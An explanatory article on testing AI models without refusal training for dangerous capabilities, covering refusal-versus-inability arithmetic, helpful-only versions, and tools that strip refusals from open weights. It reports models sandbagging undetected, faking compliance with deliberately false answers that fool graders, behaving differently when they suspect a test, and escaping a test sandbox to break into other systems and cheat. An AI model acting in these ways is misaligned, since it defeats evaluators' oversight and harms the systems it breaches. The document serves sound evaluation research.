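# Testing AI models without refusal training for dangerous capabilities

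## Why a refusal is not evidence of inability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can carry out a severely harmful task, or substantially help a person do so. Most such tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, or AI systems that do AI research with little supervision. Developers run them before releasing their most capable models, and the results help determine how strong a model's safeguards must be and whether the developer can release it at all. But developers also train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines a question about pathogens gets the same score, zero, as one that knows nothing about them. To tell the two apart, evaluators test versions of the model that do not decline.

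### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The model gets much of its knowledge of subjects like virology and network protocols from this text. A freshly pretrained model does little except continue text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, partly by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions) and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or other models score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more frequent. Reinforcement learning can add abilities as well as change how the model responds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra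 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes using reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

Models usually learn to refuse during post-training too. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes the common target as a model that stays helpful, honest and harmless even when users ask for harmful content. Refusal training rewards the model for declining certain kinds of requests, but it isn't designed to erase what the model knows about their subjects. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says that refusal training masks abilities the model still has, and that even people with few resources could access them.

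The stages are less separate than this sketch suggests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so there may be no saved copy of the model from before refusal training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments that start safety training even earlier, during pretraining.

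Developers then add further protection around the trained model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes model-level measures from system-level ones, such as user monitoring and classifiers (separate models that screen inputs and outputs). The term "safeguards" covers all of these, along with limits on who gets access. Users often cannot tell which layer stopped a request. Bowen and colleagues count any non-informative response as a refusal, whether the model itself produces it or a classifier triggers it.

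### What hangs on the test result

Several developers have published safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, has a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

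The harm a model makes possible depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's primer for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a state laboratory already has most of what it needs to cause a given harm, while a novice has hardly any of it. The model supplies some of what is missing, and a good evaluation estimates how much the user still lacks. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of evaluating this. Developers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model they already judged safe, or they test one bottleneck skill, such as guiding a novice through laboratory protocols, or they have novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help. In each case, a weak result is taken as evidence that the model is safer. The Forum therefore lists it as good practice to confirm that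 a low score reflects limited ability rather than refusal or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

Some researchers want developers to write a safety case that sets out all the reasoning from test results to release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) takes the term from British safety regulation, where six industries use it, and defines it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The developer makes the case and an evaluator, perhaps a regulator, challenges it. Few developers publish anything so formal. But a system card that reports low scores on weapons questions and concludes that the model is safe to release makes the same kind of argument while omitting most of the steps, including the ones that refusals undermine.

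### The inability claim, premise by premise

The simplest argument a developer can make is that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines inability as the claim that a system is not capable of some harmful act "even absent any safeguards". The evidence for this claim is that the model fails a test, but that failure supports the claim only if four premises hold.

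1. The model tried. Its outputs were real attempts at the tasks.
2. It had help to do its best. Evaluators call this elicitation: good prompts, suitable tools, and fine-tuning on examples of the task done well. For the most demanding threats, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving all of these until they see no more spurious failures and further effort brings little.
3. The tasks cover the threat. Nobody can ask a model to build a real weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them would also be unable to do the real thing.
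4. It still failed, ideally by a wide margin.

Clymer and colleagues set out a similar structure and add two conditions. The inability has to last for as long as the model is in use, and the people who devised the attack strategies must be roughly as good at devising them as real attackers. The premise that the model is trying is part of their requirement that it fail even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations of the task, since such training pushes a model towards attempting it. They also note that it is easy to show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success is enough, but showing that it lacks one requires ruling out every other explanation of the failure.

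A failed test is evidence of inability only to the extent that an able model would have been less likely to fail it. A model that refuses every task scores zero whether or not it could do them, so the score should not change anyone's estimate of its ability. If the model refuses only some of the tasks, the score is still informative, but it understates the model's ability.

Mistaking refusal for inability on individual tasks can undermine the whole argument that a model is safe. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, the developer wants to show that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The evidence is the model's score on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. If the model refuses every challenge,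 it scores below the apprentice. That score appears to support the claim about the proxy tasks, which supports the claim about infrastructure, which in turn supports the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Each inference is valid, but they all rest on a score that doesn't measure the model's ability, because the model never attempted the challenges.

The wording of a refusal can also mislead, because "I can't help with that" may express either a policy or a limitation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals on safety grounds from what it calls capability limitations, such as when a model says it cannot execute an action but then indicates how someone could. One answer can contain both. Sorting them by their wording proved unreliable in conversation, and the researchers used another language model as a judge.

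A model that no longer refuses may still not try. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues treated sandbagging as hypothetical and thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing. These tests measured what the model can do when instructed, and OpenAI does not claim that it sandbags unprompted. Still, removing refusals addresses only one of the ways the first premise can fail.

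### Arguing from safeguards instead

A record of refusals can support a different argument for a model's safety, but it is not evidence of inability. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the possible arguments with an analogy in which a diamond is safe from a robber because he is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), or because he does not steal (trustworthiness). If the robber says no when asked to steal, that does not show he is unable to.

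Refusal training mainly supports the argument that a model will not cause harm even though it could. To make this argument, the developer has to show that the model refuses reliably across a wide variety of circumstances, including ones the testers never tried. Clymer and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard. Users collectively may put more effort into getting around refusals than evaluators did, and rare inputs that make the model misbehave may appear in use without having appeared in testing. Classifiers and monitoring support a control argument, which holds that safeguards around the model prevent it from causing harm. Unlike an inability argument, a control argument based on these measures requires that nobody can steal the weights, since a thief could run the model without the controls.

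A developer who tests a model that refuses and then reports inability is claiming more than the test showed. The refusals are evidence that the model's safeguards worked during the test, and safeguards can fail. Inability is an attractive claim because, where it is true, it stays true whatever happens to the safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes inability arguments as relatively well established and expects early safety cases to rely on them, but it also expects them to stop working as models cross successive capability thresholds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that control arguments also depend on limited ability, because testers have to be able to match the best attack the system could devise.

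In some domains, developers can no longer claim that their models lack dangerous capabilities. OpenAI, for example, says that GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical cybersecurity threshold. In other domains, developers still make claims of inability. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, although the larger GPT-6.2 Astra does. The judgment about Sol is a claim of inability, so readers can reasonably ask whether Sol performed as well as it could on the tests it failed.

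### Which version is on the bench

A helpful-only model is trained to comply with all requests, with refusal training removed or never applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) uses the term for snapshots of the model with safeguards and other harmlessness training removed. Zhao and Dong (2025) write in *Jinx* that leading companies use such models widely for internal testing but do not share them with outside researchers. Zhao and Dong therefore made helpful-only variants of popular open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

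"Pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" mean before and after the developer applies safeguards. Bowen and colleagues would reserve "pre-mitigation" for a model that refuses nothing and is at least roughly as capable as the released model on uncontroversial subjects. Developers differ over which safeguards they count, so readers can't tell from the term alone what was tested. When a developer trains for helpfulness and refusal together, someone has to build a separate helpful-only model to serve as the pre-mitigation version.

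A safeguards-off configuration is easy to confuse with these, but it is the ordinary refusal-trained model served without its outer classifiers, and it may still refuse. OpenAI uses this configuration to test how well the model itself resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal training). It suits that purpose, but it is unsuitable for measuring ability unless someone has checked that the model complies.

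For example, a tester might give the model a security notice about a flaw in a water utility's control software and ask for a program that uses the flaw to take over the pumps.

| Version | Response if the model has the skill | Response if it lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only, or pre-mitigation in the strict sense | A working program | A program that fails, or an admission that it sees no way |
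| Safeguards-off configuration | Usually a refusal from the model, occasionally an attempt | Usually a refusal from the model, occasionally a failed attempt |
| Post-mitigation, as released | A refusal from the model or a block by a classifier | A refusal from the model or a block by a classifier |

Only the top row reliably separates the able model from the unable one.

Models in the middle row can differ widely in how often they refuse, even when they share the label "classifiers off". In the autumn of 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested variants built on one checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at a single point in training, for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One variant ran with the biological classifiers off, one, which SecureBio calls "railfree", had no biological safeguards at either level, and others had full production safeguards. When asked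 for help evading screening, an early classifiers-off variant rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models in the same configuration had refused. SecureBio reported this, and within a few weeks OpenAI supplied an updated classifiers-off variant that refused every request. The variants with production safeguards refused throughout.

### If users only ever meet the model that refuses

An obvious objection to testing the helpful-only version is that the public never gets it. It stays on the developer's servers, while the public uses a model that refuses dangerous requests, runs behind classifiers and has its traffic monitored. On this view, the released system is the one to test, and an alarming score from a version the public can't use applies only to a hypothetical product.

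One problem with the objection is that it assumes what the test is supposed to find out. Developers use capability thresholds to determine how much protection a model needs, and the Frontier Model Forum describes those thresholds as levels that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards. A developer that tests the refusing model could mistake a low score caused by the model's safeguards for evidence that it is harmless, and then cut back on safeguards.

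The rest of the reply is that the gap between the released model and the underlying one can close, in several ways.

- Safeguards fail. Bowen and colleagues observe that jailbreaks keep succeeding as attack and defence evolve, so tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do with it. Letting customers fine-tune a model can also wear its refusals away.
- Developers lift them for approved users. Security researchers need much of what attackers need, and CSIS recommends giving defenders secure access to advanced capabilities. For those users the refusals are partly gone by design.
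- Someone steals the weights. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them.
- The developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then retrain the model, as *Jinx* demonstrates, and Goemans and colleagues note that there is no effective way to take an open model offline once people have copied it.

A model may also cause harm when no one has made a harmful request. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. A high refusal rate on users' requests gives little assurance against this kind of event, which was possible because the models were able to break into systems.

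A new model can be more capable than the last one and still give users less help, as happened with GPT-6.2. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and says the new model is less useful than the old one for permitted security work. Early tests also found it less resistant to attempts to get round its rules, which led OpenAI to adjust its refusal boundaries. An evaluator who measured only what ordinary users could get might well have recorded a decline in cyber ability.

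The objection is right that a dangerous ability in the helpful-only version does not by itself rule out release. Bowen and colleagues accept that a capable model which refuses strongly may be safe to offer through a restricted interface. How much the underlying ability should matter depends on the form of release and on how long the safeguards are likely to hold. If the weights are published, the ability is nearly all that matters. If the model is hosted, the ability matters less as safeguards become harder to break. The Frontier Model Forum includes this condition in its own case for low-refusal test models, which it says approximate what motivated attackers could plausibly obtain, at least until better security and jailbreak resistance make that much harder.

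## How far refusals lower a measured score

When a model refuses some tasks on a test and attempts others, its score reflects both willingness and skill, and a reader can't tell from the total alone how much each contributed. If the evaluator counted the refusals, simple arithmetic can help separate the two.

### Splitting the score in two

The attempt rate is the share of test tasks that the model tries to do. The score then breaks down like this:

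observed score = attempt rate × success rate on attempted tasks

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 50 hacking exercises. The model refuses 30, attempts 20 and solves 8. It attempts 40% of the exercises and solves 40% of those, so its observed score is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the developer publishes only the 16%, readers will think the model solves about one in six of the exercises it tries, when it solved two in five.

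A claim that a model is unable to do something depends on the score it would have got if it had tried all 50 exercises. The model solved 8, so that score is at least 16%. If it could also have solved all 30 of the exercises it refused, the total would be 38 out of 50, or 76%. The upper limit is always the observed score plus the refusal rate, so the range of possible scores is as wide as the refusal rate, here 60 percentage points.

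Readers can quickly check a published result by adding the refusal rate to the score. A low score rules out a danger threshold only if the total is below that threshold. If the developer had set the threshold at 50%, a score of 8 solved exercises would have ruled it out only if the model had refused no more than 16.

The 40% estimate assumes that the refused exercises were about as hard as the attempted ones. They may have been harder, because refusal training targets the most harmful requests, which are often also the most advanced. For example, a model might write a simple network scanner but refuse to write a working exploit for industrial control software. If it could do only a fifth of what it refused, its full score would be 28%. The refused exercises could also have been easier, because some refusals depend on wording. A model may refuse a textbook question that names a nerve agent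 but answer a much harder question phrased in neutral technical language. If it could do three-fifths of what it refused, its full score would be 52%. The sample is also small. Even if the refusals had fallen at random, 8 successes in 20 attempts would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 22% to 61%.

Refusals lower scores more on long tasks. Many hacking tests require dozens of steps, and the model can refuse at any of them. If it refused 5% of steps, independently of one another, it would get through a ten-step task without refusing about 60% of the time, and a forty-step task about 13% of the time. A scorer that records only the final outcome would log the rest as failures. A refusal rate that looks negligible on single questions can therefore account for most of the failures on a long task.

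Refusals can also change from one run to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, and that trying again was enough to get past the refusal, The Decoder reports. A model that refuses 60% of 50 tasks on a single run may therefore attempt many more of them if the run is repeated. If it refuses at random, it will have attempted about 92% of the tasks after five tries at each, but if it always refuses the same 30, it will still have attempted only 40%. Evaluators can distinguish these cases only by repeating tasks and recording which ones the model never attempts.

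### The same chemistry asked in two ways

Bowen and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, wanted to measure dangerous chemistry knowledge in four commercial models. The companies keep their pre-mitigation versions private, so the researchers looked for questions that the released models would answer. They used WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, worded blandly enough not to trigger safeguards. The models refused almost none of them.

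To measure willingness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a would-be attacker might type. They gave the same four models only the 39 requests that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. They then used StrongREJECT, an automated grader built on a language model, to judge whether each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions | Compliance with the open-ended requests |
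|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with the open-ended ones between three and five times as often. An evaluator who used only the open-ended questions would have given the two models very different scores and might have concluded that GPT-4o was better at chemistry. A model also can't score higher than its compliance rate, so o1 could not have scored above 15% on the open-ended questions, regardless of its ability in chemistry.

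The same ceiling can keep a model's score below a danger threshold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the study, uses 60% accuracy as an example of such a threshold and stresses that the number is arbitrary. Both o1 and GPT-4o exceed it on the multiple-choice questions. None of the four models could have reached it on the open-ended requests, because even the most compliant one answered only half of them.

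Multiple-choice questions get around refusals, but they test whether a model can recognise a right answer, which is easier than producing one. They also test knowledge, while the real threat may require planning and troubleshooting. Bowen and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on what the unmitigated models could do, yet they suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell below the 60% line, might be safe even with their weights published. A lower bound can't support that conclusion, since the true figure may be well above it. The researchers do say that their findings are not definitive safety assessments.

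### Before and after on the same model

A more direct way to measure how much refusals lower a score is to give the same test to two versions of a model, one that refuses and one that doesn't. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. Bowen and colleagues made low-refusal versions of five Llama models and asked each pair both kinds of question. Each cell in the table gives the original model's result, then the low-refusal version's.

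| Model | Refusal of the open-ended requests | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-ended accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 74% → 8% | 22% → 23% | 15% → 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% → 3% | 28% → 29% | 18% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% → 8% | 54% → 52% | 18% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% → 8% | 64% → 64% | 15% → 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% → 21% | 66% → 66% | 15% → 23% |

As expected, removing refusals changed the multiple-choice scores by no more than a point or two, because the original models rarely refused those questions. Only one of the five open-ended scores rose, whereas all five should have risen if refusals had been the main thing holding them down.

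The grader is part of the problem. It recorded the original Llama 3.2 3B as answering 18% of the requests correctly while attempting only 16% of them, which is impossible. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and say they have less confidence in the open-ended accuracy than in the multiple-choice results. The sample also has only 39 requests, each worth about 2.6 points, so the one increase, from 15% to 23%, amounts to three more correct answers. The smallest model scored 22% on multiple choice, about what guessing would get on questions with four options, and a model that weak mostly gives wrong answers when it stops refusing.

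The two largest models also offer a rough test of the 40% guess in the invented case. The original Llama 3.1 70B attempted 54% of the requests and got 15% of the total right, a success rate of about 28% on those it attempted. If the refused requests had been equally hard, the low-refusal version, which attempted 92%, should have scored about 26%, but it scored 15%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the same calculation gives about 33%, and the model scored 23%. Both predictions are too high, as they would be if the original models had mostly refused the harder requests. This is weak evidence for that explanation, because there were few questions and the grader was erratic, but it shows that the simple correction can be far off.

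For closed models, only the developer can run this comparison or allow someone else to. OpenAI ran it for o1, and its December 2024 system card reported results for pre- and post-mitigation versions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Bowen and colleagues called this the most comprehensive disclosure they reviewed, although people later disputed which checkpoint the results described. At the time, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the mitigated model. It mentioned that refusals had become more frequent but gave no refusal rate, so readers could not work out even a range for the model's ability.

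### Comparing models that refuse at different rates

Refusals distort comparisons between models even more than they distort single scores. Suppose two models each solve 60% of the tasks they attempt. If one attempts every task and the other refuses three quarters of them, they score 60% and 15%, and the second model looks only a quarter as capable.

In an extreme case from 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, relaying TechCrunch's account, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. With an attempt rate near zero, there is almost no data for calculating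 a success rate, and the possible scores range from near 0% to near 100%. GLM-5.2's results need no correction for open refusals.

SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An unfinished benchmark can't support the Claude half of that comparison on cyber tasks, but published results from two government bodies are broadly consistent with it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, and lower than those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. AISI, which dates GLM-5.2 to June 2026, also matched it with Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, a lag of about four months.

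If a closed model refuses part of a test and an open model refuses nothing, the open model's lag looks shorter than it is, or disappears. Anyone estimating how soon freely downloadable models will match today's best closed ones therefore needs to know how much the closed models refused. The same is true of comparisons between versions of a single model, such as SecureBio's two classifiers-off variants.

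### Answers that only look like attempts

The arithmetic so far depends on an evaluator being able to tell when a model refuses. The simplest method is a keyword count, which searches each response for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" and treats everything else as an attempt. But a model can withhold help without using any such phrase, for example by answering a request for an explosives recipe with a history of explosives, or with a recipe that contains a deliberate error. A keyword count would record both responses as attempts.

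Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) studied the deliberate errors in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B responded to a harmful chemistry request by describing how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. A reader without a chemistry degree might well think the model had revealed dangerous knowledge.

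A first experiment tested how often models would choose to fake compliance. It gave more than 80 models a set of plainly harmful requests and three options: refuse, comply, or pretend to comply with a harmless fake. The models reasoned about the choice, picked an option and responded accordingly. Many preferred faking to refusing. In Google's Gemini family the preference grew with each generation and with model size, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never faked. Faking was not significantly linked to the type of post-training, whether the model reasoned before answering, or its general tendency to lie. An evaluator therefore can't predict from a model's family or ability whether it will fake.

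They then told the models to fake compliance, discarded open refusals and changes of subject, and ran the remaining answers through eight widely used automated graders. The fakes fooled all eight, and more capable models produced more convincing ones. Two of the graders, StrongREJECT and HarmScore, are designed partly to separate compliance from accuracy, so they give low scores to vague answers with nothing usable in them. But they still can't distinguish a correct synthesis from a plausible false one. Bowen and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, so some of the compliance they recorded may have been faked.

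In both experiments, the researchers either offered faking as an option or told the model to do it, so the results don't show how often models fake unprompted in an ordinary capability test. There is some anecdotal evidence that they do. Panfilov and colleagues cite red-team reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of responses that seemed to go along with a jailbreak while staying within policy, and which caused errors in automated grading. They distinguish faking from sandbagging, in which a model deceives the evaluator about what it can do. A model that fakes is deceiving a user it takes to be malicious, but the evaluator plays that user during a test, so the effect on the score is much the same.

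Whether a fake raises or lowers the score depends on the grading method. If a language model without the relevant expertise judges whether an answer looks harmful, fakes count as successes and the tested model seems more dangerous than its answers demonstrate. If the evaluator uses an objective check, such as comparing answers to a key or testing whether a program breaks into the practice system, fakes count as failed attempts and the model seems less able than it is. The second error is more serious when the evaluator is claiming that a model lacks a capability. In the example with 50 exercises, the model attempted 20 and failed 12. If 6 of those failures were deliberate, it made only 14 real attempts and succeeded at 57% of them, and the highest score it might have achieved rises from 76% to 88%.

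An objective check can show that an answer is wrong, but not why. To find out why, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recognise dishonesty from the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. To validate the probes, they told models to give wrong answers to problems with known solutions. The models still got some right, and in the larger models the probes reliably distinguished those answers from the wrong ones. The probes also flagged the fake harmful answers as deceptive. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a closed model can't use probes, because probing requires access to the model's internals. They can instead have experts check a sample of answers for errors that the model avoids when the subject is harmless.

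### Ability that survives behind a failed answer

A model can also fail a harmful task without refusing or faking, and still be close to having the ability. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) identified the weights in several Llama and Qwen models that contribute most to harmful answers and matter least for ordinary work. They set these weights, about one in every 100,000 to 200,000, to zero. The models then gave far fewer harmful answers, even under jailbreaks that had worked before, and lost little on general benchmarks. When the researchers also removed the altered models' ability to refuse, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text.

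On a capability test, that would look like inability, because the model would attempt most tasks and succeed at almost none. But the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and a small amount of further training largely restored the harmful answers. The researchers conclude that they had disrupted the models' ability to produce such answers but left the knowledge in place. These were laboratory alterations, and ordinary refusal training does not necessarily have the same effect. Still, someone with the weights could have restored the ability with little further training, which supports Clymer and colleagues' condition that a model must fail even after fine-tuning.

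The altered models also became more cautious in general and refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. Refusals can spread to related subjects, so evaluators have reason to count them even on proxy tasks chosen for being harmless.

### What the model takes the test to be

The attempt rate can also vary with the purpose a model infers for the request. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for some of them this reasoning includes statements that the request may be a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) examined what kind of test the model inferred. They ran 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to prompt such statements 500 times each on the open model Qwen3-32B, and used another language model to sort the responses.

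Qwen3-32B refused 35% of the time when it voiced no suspicion, 43% when it guessed that the user was testing its capabilities (for instance, whether it could follow detailed instructions), and 80% when it guessed that the user was testing its safety. When it voiced a vague suspicion without naming a purpose, it refused 77% of the time. The pattern is weaker but still clear when each of the 55 requests counts equally, with refusal rates of 39% for no suspicion, 49% for a suspected capability test and 74% for a suspected safety test.

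A model that solves 40% of the tasks it attempts and refuses at the rates Zhuang and Aranguri first measured would score about 26% if it did not suspect a test, 23% if it thought the evaluator was testing its capabilities, and 8% if it thought the evaluator was testing its safety, even though its ability would be the same each time. A questionnaire of blunt questions about weapons resembles a safety test more than a programming exercise does, so a model might score lower on it for that reason alone.

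These figures are correlations from a workshop paper on a single model and a set of requests chosen for being suspicious. The most alarming requests might cause both the suspicion and the refusals. To test for cause and effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences such as "the user is testing my ability to follow complex instructions" into the model's reasoning and let it continue. They report a difference of about 22 percentage points between one capability sentence and one safety sentence, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Safety sentences raised compliance according to the results section, while capability sentences lowered refusals according to the discussion. Until this is resolved, evaluators have no good basis for choosing a wording that would reliably make a model try, and telling a model that it is taking a capability test is no substitute for counting how often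 it refuses.

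## Choosing or making the version to test

Since no wording reliably makes a model try, an evaluator who wants to measure ability needs a version that doesn't refuse. Developers sometimes have one saved from earlier in training, and sometimes have to make one. Outside researchers can remove the refusals from a model whose weights they can download, but with a closed model they can only look for questions it will answer. These versions can give different scores on the same test, and most of them tend to understate the model's ability.

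### A checkpoint from before refusal training

The easiest version to obtain is a checkpoint that the developer saved before teaching the model to refuse. If refusal training came last and did nothing else, this checkpoint would have all the abilities of the finished model. But developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together, as Bowen and colleagues noted. The last checkpoint without refusal training is then the base model, which has only been pretrained. It lacks the later training in reasoning and following instructions, so it can fail tasks that the released model would complete.

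Base models can also refuse harmful requests. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three small open base models and to the chat models built on them. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds refused only 3% of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they may have missed some.

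One possible cause is that text written by ChatGPT, including its refusals, has spread across the web and into pretraining data. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developer had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that the Qwen models may have learned partly from synthetic text and instruction examples. These explanations don't fit LLaMA 1 7B well, because it refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predate ChatGPT.

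Some of LLaMA 1's refusals were claims that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals", and on a capability test they would look like inability. Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare prompt and 100% when the prompt introduced it as a polite and helpful assistant. Evaluators who use a base model therefore have to count refusals as carefully as with any other version.

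Some researchers now build safety measures into pretraining, which makes it even harder to find a version of a model from before any safety training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered harmful web text and rewrote some of it to explain the dangers. They also added dialogues in which an assistant declines harmful requests, and tags that mark unsafe passages. A model with 1.7 billion weights trained on this material complied with 8.4% of the harmful requests on safety benchmarks, down from 38.8%.

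If these measures start on the first day of pretraining, no earlier checkpoint exists. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes models of the same size in which the measures started later, after 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). A checkpoint from just before the 60% mark would not have been trained on refusal dialogues, but it would also lack the last two fifths of its pretraining. To get a finished model without the measures, a developer would have to repeat much or all of pretraining, which would be very expensive.

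The measures seem to reduce general ability only slightly, so developers have no strong reason to avoid them. Average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2% across the starting points. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining mix to improve a model's later behaviour. It also reports a marginal effect on general ability, and finds that the method complements post-training.

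### A helpful-only model trained for the purpose

A developer without a usable early checkpoint can take a late one and train it further until it complies with every request. The main advantage of this version over a base model is that it keeps the abilities the model gained in post-training. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in this way. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and they report that this kind of training can preserve scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

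With a closed model, only the developer can train a version without refusals, though it can let outside testers use the result. This requires an extra training run and checks that the run removed the refusals without damaging anything else. Testers can also use a helpful-only version to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the public model with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, as Wallace and colleagues did with o3, an earlier closed OpenAI model.

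People disagree about whether it is enough to test a model that complies with requests. In the discussion under Kissane and colleagues' post, one commenter argues that evaluators must also fine-tune a helpful-only model towards the attacker's goal to bring out everything it can do. Another replies that evaluators can get past refusals without fine-tuning, and that bringing out stronger abilities is a separate matter. Both points fit the structure of an inability claim, which rests on the premises that the model tried and that it had help to do its best. Using a helpful-only model addresses the first premise, but the second may require further training, especially if attackers will be able to do such training themselves.

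### Removing refusals from a finished model

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove many of its refusals, either by further training or by editing the model's internals directly. To measure the effect, FAR.AI built a set of open-source tools, which Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) present in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The "safety gap" is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that capability as follows:

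effective dangerous capability = accuracy on harmless proxy questions × compliance with dangerous requests

They measured accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test whose chemistry part Bowen and colleagues used. They read the model's choice from the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D, which gave them an answer even when the model was about to refuse. To measure compliance, they gave the model 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons and scored its responses with the StrongREJECT grader. They also asked it harmless trivia questions to check whether removing the refusals had made its answers worse.

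Dombrowski and colleagues ran these tests on five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights.

| Measure | Original models | After removing refusals | Differences by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology questions | About 55% to 85% | About the same | Rises steadily, from 55% at 1B to 85% at 405B |
| Compliance with dangerous requests | Usually below 5% | Up to 95% | The original 70B model complied far more often than the rest |
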